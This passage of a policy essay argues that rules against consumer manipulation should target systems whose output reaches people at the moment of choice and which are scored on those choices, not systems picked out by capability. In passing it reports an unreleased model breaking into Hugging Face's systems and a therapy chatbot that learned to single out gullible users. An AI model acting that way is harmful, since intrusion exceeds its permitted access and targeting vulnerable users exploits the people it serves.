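The older framework remains in use alongside the new one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise the older framework after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention persuasion.

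That break-in is a good argument for sorting systems by capability. No consumer was using the model, so a rule based on consumer contact would not have covered it, yet it still did damage outside the company. But capability is a poor way to find the systems that manipulate consumers. The therapy chatbot that learned to single out gullible users ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A feed ranker would fall far below either company's threshold. Conversely, a highly capable assistant that answers honestly and has no sales goal could need expensive testing for manipulation because of what somebody else might make it do.

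### Software that fits none of the categories

The program that picks the grocery firm's cancellation message is very simple and may not count as AI at all. Keeping grocery customers isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the firm could profile its members for this purpose without making the program high-risk. Article 50 and the companion laws don't apply because the program sends a message rather than holding a conversation, and it has no capabilities that would interest Google DeepMind or OpenAI. If it frightens people with a false shortage, only general consumer law is likely to stop it.

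This would matter less if lawmakers sorted systems only to add duties to a universal ban on unfair selling, which is roughly how the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would work. They would still have to decide which companies should keep extra records or face inspection. It would help them to know whether a system's output reaches people while they are making a choice, and whether the company scores the system on what those people choose. Knowing how broad the system is won't help them decide.

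The cancellation program, the feed ranker and the airline's assistant with its sales target meet both conditions, while the route planner and the laboratory's coding model meet neither. A pharmacy chatbot scored only on the accuracy of its answers would meet just the first, and would need checks for mistakes more than for manipulation.

Nearly every online shop runs tests scored on sales, so a rule built on these two facts would cover a great many harmless businesses. Any duty it imposed would have to be light. A small shop could reasonably keep a list of the measures it optimises for and the messages it tested, and a regulator could ask for the list when customers complained. Full audits would make sense only for companies with many users, or where there was evidence that a company's customers were unusually easy to exploit.
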